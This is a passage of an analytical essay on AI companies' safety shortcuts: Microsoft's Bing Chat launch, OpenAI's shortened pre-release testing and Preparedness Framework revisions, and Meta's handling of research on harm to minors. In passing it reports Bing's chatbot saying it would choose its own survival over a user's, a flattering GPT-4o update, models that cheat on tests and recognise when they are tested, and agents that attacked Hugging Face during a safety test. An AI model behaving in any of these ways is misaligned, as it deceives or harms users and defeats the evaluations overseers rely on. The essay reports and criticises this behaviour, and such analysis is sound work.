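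Some users of the chatbot in India complained. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with drawing attention to the evidence. One user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another thought Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. Semafor found that the customer service representative who replied was unsure what the post was about. These users may not have been talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft told Semafor it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models.

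### The launch and Google's reply

Microsoft presented Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 and began admitting users from a waiting list. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that its researchers, policy experts and engineers had jointly studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them. Within days, some users found that in long conversations the chatbot became hostile or infatuated and called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

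Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. It started to relax the limits within a week and, according to Digital Trends, eased them gradually as it refined the model.

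In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Tay was soon repeating racial slurs, and the company withdrew it in less than 24 hours. Semafor argues that executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but should have known that chatbots misbehave when users provoke them.

Google was also in a hurry, and announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. After Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked colleagues not to launch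 it.

Two companies under similar pressure therefore took similar risks within weeks of each other, as one would expect if competition explains much of the haste. Google was already reacting to ChatGPT, whose success had alarmed it in December 2022, and to the expected launch of a Bing chatbot, which the press had been predicting since January. Bing Chat's arrival can only have added to that pressure, which complicates the idea that Microsoft's launch caused Google's.

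### What haste could signal

The economist Michael Spence set out the standard condition for an informative signal in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A signal can reveal a hidden quality only if it costs less for those who have the quality than for those who don't. In his example, the signal is education. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker, who finds studying easier, 1/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else.

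The less able worker does not bother if 2 − y < 1, so y must be greater than 1

The able worker studies if 2 − y/2 > 1, so y must be less than 2

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful. If studying cost both groups of workers the same, either both would study or neither would, whatever the requirement, and employers would learn nothing from a diploma.

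Haste could work the same way. A company might launch a chatbot after little testing so that investors conclude its model hardly needs any. Suppose investors add $50 billion to the value of a company they believe has a sound model. Suppose also that the expected cost of a hasty launch, in embarrassment and repairs, is $20 billion for a company with a sound model and $80 billion for a company with a poor one. Only the company with the sound model will launch in haste, so investors will be right to infer that its model is sound. But if the expected cost to the company with the poor model is $40 billion, both companies will launch in haste, and investors will learn nothing from it.

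The events of February 2023 don't fit the informative version very well. Google lost $100 billion in market value after one wrong answer about a telescope. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from a retailer's financial report, which the researcher Dmitri Brereton pointed out about a week later, but investors barely reacted. The most likely reason is that Google handled around nine-tenths of the world's web searches and Bing only a few per cent, so Google had far more to lose if people stopped trusting its answers. Microsoft risked little by rushing, whether its model was good or bad. Observers could safely infer from its haste only that its search business was small, which was already public knowledge.

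A company might instead rush a launch to influence a rival, and Thomas Schelling's work is more relevant to that case. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a party can gain by visibly giving up its own freedom to back down. If two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends and one throws away his steering wheel, the other has to stop to avoid a crash. This works only if the second driver sees it happen, believes it can't be undone and would rather stop than crash.

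Microsoft's launch was a poor way to frighten Google out of the market, if that was Microsoft's aim. Google certainly saw the launch, but Microsoft could retreat, and within ten days it partly did by limiting the length of conversations. Google was also unlikely to give way, because search advertising was its main source of income.

The repeated game of Cimpeanu and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that committing to shortcuts is good strategy. With their round payoffs, a developer's commitment to being unsafe can make its rival careful only if the probability of exposure is between 43% and 58%. At 50%, the committed developer would earn 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 per round. If it committed to being safe instead, its rival would take the shortcuts, get caught half the time and lose the market when it did, so the safe developer would earn 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.8. A developer can therefore gain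 from commitment in this game, but it gains more by committing to safety than to shortcuts.

### Whom Microsoft wanted to impress

When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance. He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." His remarks are unusually direct evidence that he was thinking about how the launch would look to Google and the public.

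It is weaker evidence that Microsoft was using a safety shortcut as the signal. Nadella wanted Google to respond, whereas Schelling's driver wants the other car to stop. Nadella also wanted people to notice that Microsoft had moved first, which is different from wanting them to notice that it had tested too little. Smith publicly assured people that Microsoft had assessed the technology thoroughly, which would have been odd if the company had wanted credit for skipping precautions. It seems more likely that Microsoft wanted to be seen launching early and accepted some risk that the chatbot would behave badly to do so.

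The India test can't have been a signal to outsiders, because Microsoft did not publicise it and at first denied that it had involved GPT-4. Some OpenAI employees did know about it, and Campbell's concern about precedent was in effect that such employees would start to see the review as optional if a partner could skip it without consequences.

Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) counts any visible act that carries information about a company as a signal, whether or not anyone meant it to, so this would qualify. For the signal to be deliberate, somebody at Microsoft would have had to skip the review to teach OpenAI's staff that lesson, or perhaps to impress a superior, as people sometimes do with destructive acts that prove their loyalty. No witness has described either motive.

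### Trade-off or poor coordination

The best-supported explanation for the February launch is a knowing trade-off. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, warning that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* and The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* both relay the report. Microsoft went ahead despite the warning, and it had a clear commercial motive. It had told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion in annual revenue.

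OpenAI had its own interest in a slower Bing launch, though, because it would have left ChatGPT with less competition. Digital Trends notes that the two companies were trying to make money from similar products and sometimes dealt with the same customers. OpenAI's warning turned out to be accurate, but Microsoft executives had some reason to discount it at the time.

Microsoft may also have sincerely disagreed with OpenAI's warning. In a blog post a week after the launch, it argued that the only way to improve such a product was to have people use it. Someone could honestly have thought the risk tolerable, since the company had limited the number of users and could change the software overnight, and the danger OpenAI had warned of was a chatbot saying false or alarming things. Microsoft's internal reply to the warning, if there was one, could show whether the disagreement was sincere.

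Poor coordination explains the neglected complaints better than any strategy. They were posted on Microsoft's own forum, where a representative who didn't recognise the product answered them, and Parakhin's team missed them. For the ignorance to be deliberate, someone would have had to arrange this. Parakhin's public claim that there had been no such feedback counts against that, because anyone could check it, and people soon did. An executive who had taken care not to know about complaints would probably have avoided the subject.

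The India test is harder to classify. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it and Microsoft proceeded without clearance, which suggests a deliberate choice, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. One possibility is that OpenAI's advice came from junior staff and never reached whoever approved the test at Microsoft, in which case poor coordination could explain much of what happened. Another is that a manager at Microsoft heard the objection, went ahead and kept quiet. Knowing who approved the test and which messages that person had read would probably settle the question, but neither is public.

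The joint board may have made confusion more likely, because each company could assume that the other would enforce the review, and an OpenAI employee had no authority to stop a Microsoft product. But the rule was simple. It required a review before deployment, and a team about to give the public an unreleased model had an obvious reason to ask whether the review had taken place.

### Signalling care

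Developers also try to show that they are careful. Rosenstock calls this beneficence signalling, meaning all the ways developers convey that their technology and methods are likely to benefit society. Published principles are an obvious example, but she argues that statements of commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. Outsiders can't observe a company's intentions, and a company that merely wants to please its customers can publish the same principles as an honest one.

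Rosenstock therefore looks for signals that are difficult to fake. Some gazelles leap high into the air when they see a predator, which is hard to do unless they are agile enough to escape. Harmless frogs, however, can copy the bright colours that poisonous frogs use as a warning. A signal that is easy to copy can still work if sending it requires a sacrifice that honest senders can bear. This is close to Spence's condition, although Rosenstock takes her model from biology and does not assume that anyone is calculating.

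By this test, Microsoft's promises varied in quality. In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised to have experts independent of its product teams attack any high-risk system before deployment to find its weaknesses, and to share summaries of the results. Publishing such results hurts a company more if its systems do badly, so doing so could be an informative signal. But Microsoft promised to share the summaries only with "key stakeholders as appropriate", which leaves it free to keep a bad result from the public. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* includes a later promise, made under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, to pause development and deployment if the company finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. This promise requires almost nothing of Microsoft until such a risk appears, and the company itself judges whether one has.

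The company's submission to the AI Safety Summit is a subtler example. In it, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had set up the joint board's processes well before any regulation required them, and had used them to review several models, including GPT-4. It did not mention that a version of GPT-4 had reached users in India before the review. Rosenstock describes how companies can mislead without saying anything untrue, by emphasising a good result and leaving out a related bad one. Readers assume that they have been told what matters. Readers of the submission would naturally have assumed that models had to pass the board's review before release, but Microsoft had bypassed it at least once.

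Microsoft's limits on Bing conversations were probably more informative than its promises, because imposing them meant sacrificing some of the product's usefulness while it was competing for attention. Rosenstock mentions a model she built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players who have broken off cooperation can apologise. Apologies help to restore cooperation if they require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, and if the players expect to meet again. The limits were somewhat like such an apology, although a company that cared only about its newspaper coverage would also have imposed them.

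Rosenstock warns that companies that send such expensive signals may lose ground to those that don't. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant whom Semafor cites, called for new laws in 2023 because he thought it hopeless to expect companies to make great financial sacrifices that the law does not require. A legal duty to submit to outside review would bind rivals too, but it would make the review less useful as a signal, since merely obeying the law does not show that a company is more careful than its competitors.

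## OpenAI's pre-release safety reviews, 2023–2025

From 2023 to 2025, no American law required OpenAI to review its models before releasing them, so the reviews depended on the company's own rules and the people who applied them. One check was the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. In December 2023 the company added its Preparedness Framework, a public document that explains how it tests models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and how it will respond to the results. The evidence from disputes over these reviews consists of sworn testimony about what Altman told a colleague, staff complaints about a deadline, and a written rule about what OpenAI may do if a competitor is careless.

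### What Altman told Murati

On 6 May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched a video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

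Peters does not name the model. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

OpenAI did not take a shortcut here, because the review went ahead, but Murati's testimony is evidence that its chief executive, Altman, may have tried to take one. The testimony is better evidence that Altman's statement was wrong than that he knew it was wrong. Murati called the difference between Altman and Kwon a "misalignment", and Altman could have taken a tentative remark from Kwon as a decision. There was also a real legal question, because the joint board's rule applied to models above certain capability thresholds, and someone might honestly have doubted whether a cheaper variant of a model the board had already reviewed needed another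 review.

A similar story makes an innocent mistake less likely. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In both stories, Altman reported more permission than the reviewers or lawyers had given. However, the stories are not fully independent, because people who have compared notes about a colleague tend to interpret his later ambiguous remarks in the same way. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes how Murati passed material about Altman to his co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who took his concerns to the directors in a 52-page memo. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's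 concerns had advanced the board's own.

Even if Altman lied about the lawyers, he may not have thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. The reported testimony contains no mention of a particular danger in the model or of a warning that reached him. He could have knowingly accepted a safety risk for some other benefit, or he could have thought the risk was tiny and the review a waste of time, in which case he was dishonest about the rule but sincerely disagreed about the danger. The testimony doesn't show which. It is evidence against organisational drift, because in Murati's account one identifiable person tried to get a model past a review that another executive thought necessary.

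Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her complaint that he told one person one thing and another the opposite. It also reports that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. This makes it harder to portray her as a safety campaigner whom Altman overruled. thezvi quotes The New Yorker on another episode that also weakens that portrayal. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling very advanced AI, but four people who worked on or with the team put the actual share at 1% to 2%. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

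Murati's complaints about management are relevant to safety because they describe the conditions in which people skip reviews. Field quotes a September 2022 document in which Murati told Altman that "constant panic" caused chaos, and that the company tried to do everything fast because it was always under pressure to change priorities. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman held that it did not matter how they got there. OpenAI gave no public account of its haste at the time, but the document dates from two months before ChatGPT's release, when Google had not yet started to hurry. The pressure inside OpenAI therefore cannot have been simply a reaction to the race that ChatGPT set off.

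### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), one of Musk's lawyers asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so." He acknowledged that he had heard people call him a liar. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Neither Bloomberg nor KTVU reports him giving his own account of the conversation about the legal department.

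OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined its board in August 2024. He testified that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so his experience on the board covers only the company's later practice.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, which concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and the enrichment of its leaders. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the verdict did not resolve Murati's accusation that Altman had not told her the truth, or decide whether OpenAI's safety reviews were adequate.

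Kwon's messages to Altman before the conversation with Murati would probably show whether Altman invented the clearance or misunderstood it. The full transcript of Murati's deposition would also help, because press accounts of it conflict. Bloomberg reported that she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among the executives, while Khaleej Times reported that she said this about Altman.

### A launch date for GPT-4o

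OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that safety staff had to fit a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had nine days, also citing unnamed sources. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that the team had completed the tests but had decided not to work that way again.

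These accounts are compatible. The Preparedness Framework set no minimum length for testing, so OpenAI could complete every test on its list in a week and keep its written promise, while critics could still say that a week was too short to do the tests well. By the company's own standard, the review's value depends on whether a bad result could have stopped the launch. In a letter to Altman, two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, cite OpenAI's statement, made eight days after the release, that its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations ahead of deployment. Even a hurried test was worth something if OpenAI's leaders were willing to move the 13 May launch, but the review could not have protected anyone if they would have launched that day whatever the group recommended.

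The tests found nothing that would have barred the release. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published that August, rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium" risk, only just above "low", and the company's rules at the time barred the release only of models rated above medium. That does not show that a week was enough, because hurried tests can miss problems.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after the launch. That would make the launch date a deliberate signal, but the short test was probably a side effect. OpenAI claimed that it had not cut corners, which would be odd if it had wanted credit for taking risks. The same is true of Microsoft's assurances about Bing Chat.

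Leaders may have made a knowing trade-off, keeping the launch date even though they knew the tests needed more than a week. Or they may have drifted into the shortcut by setting the date before anyone knew how long the new tests would take, then leaving the safety staff to cope. Leike resigned in the week of the launch and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He led a safety team and had already complained about its resources, so senior people had probably heard the criticism before, which makes a knowing trade-off more likely.

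There is also evidence of drift. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the economics and politics of AI, that OpenAI compartmentalized information about safety procedures, so even staff could not be sure what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises or who was responsible. Obsolete also reports that OpenAI reassigned the head of its Preparedness team in July 2024, and that his successor had left the role by April 2025. Frequent leadership changes make it easier for a team to forget why it resolved never to do something again.

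To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know who set the launch date and what that person had heard about the time needed for testing.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing of new models from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the process. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons. One current tester called this reckless and said the company should be becoming more cautious.

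The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the decline. OpenAI spent those six months making the model safer as well as testing it, and Microsoft gave a version to users in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it. The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative. In 2024, OpenAI's staff saw a test of about a week as an exception they did not want to repeat, but a year later testers described something similar as normal. Normalisation of deviance would produce this pattern, but a deliberate decision to test less would produce much the same one.

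OpenAI replied that it could test faster because it had automated many of its tests, and that it ran them on versions close to the final model. A spokesperson told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it was not very fair to say it had reduced testing.

Automation could in principle make up for a shorter test, but it would have to be very effective. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Suppose that people searching by hand need 60 days on average to find such a capability, with the same chance of success every day. Their chance of finding it in a seven-day test is

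1 − (59/60)⁷ ≈ 11%

Testers would have a 95% chance of finding the capability in 180 days. If automation lets them do ten days' work in one, they would have a 69% chance of finding it in a week. To match six months of testing without automation in that week, they would need to work about 26 times as fast. A computer can easily work through a fixed list of questions at that speed, but such a speedup is much less plausible for dangers nobody has thought to list, which a long search is most useful for finding.

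Testing a near-final version has a similar problem. It saves time and may be just as informative if the remaining changes are small, but the results are weaker evidence about the released model if the company keeps training it afterwards. Comparing the results for the two versions would show how much this matters. To judge the reduction as a whole, outsiders would also need to know how many hours people and computers spent on each test, since a process that takes fewer days may be more efficient or just less thorough.

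### The case for learning from release

OpenAI has a more ambitious defence of early release, which it calls iterative deployment and set out in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It argues that developers cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so they learn more by releasing it than by studying it in private. If they release a series of gradually stronger models, they discover mistakes while the models are still weak, and society has time to adapt. On this view, a company that worked in secret for years and then released something very powerful would be taking a larger risk. Anyone who believes this can shorten a test in good faith, so it is the best argument that sincere disagreement explains the safety shortcuts.

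The argument for learning through gradual release has some force, but it doesn't really justify short tests. A company can test a model for two months, release it to a thousand people and then expand access. This takes longer and may let a competitor get ahead, but that is a separate concern from learning. OpenAI's releases have also been gradual mainly in the sense that each model is somewhat stronger than the last, and a new model can reach many millions of users within days.

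Learning from release also works only if people notice the harm, the company can undo it and nobody suffers too badly in the meantime. A chatbot's insults to its users meet these conditions fairly well. If a model helps one person make a biological weapon, the company may learn about it only after an attack, when it is too late to prevent the harm by withdrawing the model.

On 25 April 2025, in the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it flattered them and encouraged bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In its own account, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It went ahead because its automated tests and trials with a small group of users looked good, a decision it admitted was wrong. The automated tests had missed the problem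 because none of them measured flattery. The incident shows both the strength and the weakness of OpenAI's position, since release revealed the problem within days, but some of its testers had already noticed signs of it.

Testers have since reported similar difficulties. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), some said they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits, so a few more days alone would not have solved their problem. Axios does not name the developers, so the complaint concerns the industry more than OpenAI.

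Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is testing them. This weakens OpenAI's case for automation, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass many automated checks as easily as a few. Chan also said that testers have to stay on good terms with developers, who give them access voluntarily. Testers may therefore complain in public less than they would like to, although those who sell evaluations also have a commercial interest in longer ones.

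In the week after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important barrier. A capable model with bad aims, he said, can do harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, public release comes too late to reveal such dangers early, and a longer test just before release also starts too late.

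### A rule for careless competitors

OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, within a week of the Financial Times report. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

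The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm once another developer has released an equally dangerous model without them. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a certain poison, a poisoner whom ChatGPT refuses can use that chatbot instead. This is reasonable up to a point, but a second unguarded chatbot may reach more people or explain things better. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable to its own, and it has a commercial interest in what it decides.

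Critics thought the clause invited a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was "basically signaling" that none of its safety promises were fixed. In principle, such a rule could instead deter competitors from cutting corners, but the round payoffs of Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that the deterrent is weak. A developer that abandons its precautions while its rival stays safe raises its payoff from 1 to 2.4. If it expects the rival to abandon precautions too, it can still raise its payoff from 1 to 2. The threat removes less than a third of the gain, and OpenAI's promise to remain more careful than its competitor weakens the threat further.

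The revision also allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a high-risk model if it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model with more than a medium risk. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of use and monitoring instead. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought this reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving less priority to risks just as their systems come closer to posing them. Her worry has some support, because GPT-4o's persuasion rating had narrowly crossed from low to medium the year before.

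Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which have had extra training that might bring out dangerous skills. He was still glad to see an updated framework, and noted that OpenAI was not strictly required to write one.

Drift is a poor explanation for the clause, because people at OpenAI drafted, approved and published it. The clause shows more directly than any anonymous complaint that they expected competition to affect how careful the company would be. But it is only a permission until OpenAI uses it, and two explanations fit it about equally well. The people who wrote it may have sincerely believed that safeguards lose much of their value once a rival has dropped its own, or they may have wanted to avoid losing customers to that rival. Earlier drafts and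 the comments on them could show which consideration came first, and whether anyone proposed a stricter test than OpenAI's own judgement of its competitors.

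## Meta's handling of evidence about harm to minors

Former Meta employees say the company's lawyers stopped researchers from discovering or recording harm to children, so that Meta could later deny having known. If they are right, this was deliberate ignorance. The accusation differs from those at OpenAI, where people argued over reviews that were rushed or that someone tried to avoid. Most of the evidence concerns virtual reality headsets and social media, but Meta also develops AI models, and its written rules for chatbots make a useful comparison.

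In 2021, former Meta employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. Critics could now quote Meta's own studies against it, which gave the company's lawyers a reason to worry about future studies.

### What the researchers told the Senate

On 9 September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers who had studied safety in virtual reality, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. They said that after Haugen's disclosure, Meta required researchers studying sensitive subjects to get an assigned lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports. Savage said the company told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing.

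In January 2023, Sattizahn launched a survey of VR users. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) reports that 44% of users said they had experienced harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. According to the transcript *Hidden Harms* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026), a legal team then told him the survey would not run again unless he removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm. He said lawyers had told him dozens of times that such data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would reveal that Meta knew about the harm.

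The reason he gives matters more than the removal. Companies routinely drop survey questions, often because the answers are unreliable or the survey is too long. A lawyer who drops a question because the answer would prove what the company knew is protecting its ability to deny that knowledge.

Sattizahn also said that lawyers required outside contractors to collect the data for nearly every study he ran. He said the lawyers told him this was so the contractors could erase anything too sensitive. He adds in his written statement that this let Meta claim it did not "know" the findings.

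During an interview at a family's home in Germany, where Meta had resumed headset sales in 2022, a boy said that someone in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine. Sattizahn testified that Meta had the team delete its notes and recordings. PBS News' *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025), citing a Washington Post report, attributes the order to Sattizahn's supervisor, which leaves it unclear whether a lawyer was behind it.

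Meta told reporters that privacy rules require it to delete information about children under 13 if it lacks verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn said the mother was in the room and kept asking her son to go on, which Sattizahn took as explicit consent. Her encouragement may not have met the legal standard, so the deletion could have been lawful. But the Post reported that the final report left out the allegation, and privacy rules would not explain that omission, since the researchers could have described the allegation without identifying the child.

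Meta also denied the wider accusation. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) quotes a spokeswoman, Dani Lever, who said that the critics had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Another spokesman pointed to more than 180 studies, some of them on harm to young people. Even if both statements are true, they don't address Sattizahn and Savage's complaints, which were about particular questions and findings. Sattizahn told the senators that Meta needed some research as a paper trail.

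The testimony deserves some weight, because both witnesses spoke under oath and described events that Meta's files could confirm or refute. But it is still an allegation, and Meta's lawyers did not cross-examine the witnesses. Senator Grassley also said that Meta had fired Sattizahn six months after he raised legal concerns, which may have left him resentful. When Senator Klobuchar asked whether Meta had restricted research to preserve plausible deniability, Sattizahn just said "Yes", which is weaker evidence than his account of what the lawyers told him because he was only agreeing with her conclusion.

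### What the courts decided about the lawyers' advice

Better evidence that Meta's lawyers intervened in research comes from a 2023 lawsuit about social media, in which the District of Columbia alleged that Meta had violated the District's consumer protection law. During discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents, Meta handed over four sets of messages between researchers and then demanded them back. It claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential.

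Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the four messages in private and described them in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025. Two relay advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounts advice about a presentation on harmful content that researchers planned to give to executives.

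Williams ruled that Meta could not use privilege to take the documents back. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. The District only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than a verdict requires. She said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice.

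Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine, so it is fairly well established that researchers believed the lawyers were telling them to remove and limit research to reduce liability. The District has not proved that anyone removed a finding or that Meta committed fraud. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed."

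Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to intervene, and the court declined in July. The court said it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding about fraud (MLex, 2026, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*), so the judges could leave Williams's order in place without agreeing with her.

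*No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Emily Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California sided with Meta in related litigation in January, declining to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain documents about its research on young users. The plaintiffs had argued that lawyers were telling employees to alter documents that Meta had a duty to preserve. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (EDRM, 2026) reports that the court read the communications in private and found that the advice was not what the plaintiffs claimed.

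The disagreement is partly about what lawyers normally do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supports Meta's appeal, warns that Williams's reasoning could expose routine legal advice. Lawyers often have good reason to edit a researcher's report. If she calls a practice "illegal" without knowing the law, she may be wrong, and her mistake could badly hurt the company in court. But a lawyer who has her delete an accurate finding about harm to teenagers changes the company's record of that harm.

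Comparing drafts would show which kind of editing took place. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May Magistrate Judge Peter Kang again refused to apply the exception, this time to messages in which lawyers urged changes to a slide deck. But he ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck. If the findings stayed the same across versions and only the legal vocabulary changed, Meta's explanation would look much stronger.

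Courts have been wary of using the VR testimony in the social media cases. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta a broad ruling on privilege but questioned whether Sattizahn's VR work was relevant to claims about social media. A Los Angeles judge had already restricted his testimony in a similar case. The VR testimony and the D.C. documents support each other to some extent, since they describe similar advice given to different research teams in the same period, but they don't prove the same events.

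### Why a company might prefer not to know

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a service aimed at a general audience must get parental consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13 only if it actually knows the user is a child. Savage testified that if Meta got better at identifying its users' ages, it would have to close so many accounts that its engagement figures would fall noticeably. She had proposed a study of users' ages called Project Horton. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with more than $1 million in funding, but somebody then cancelled it without explanation. Savage suspected Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but only because she knew of nobody else who could have overruled the chief technology officer.

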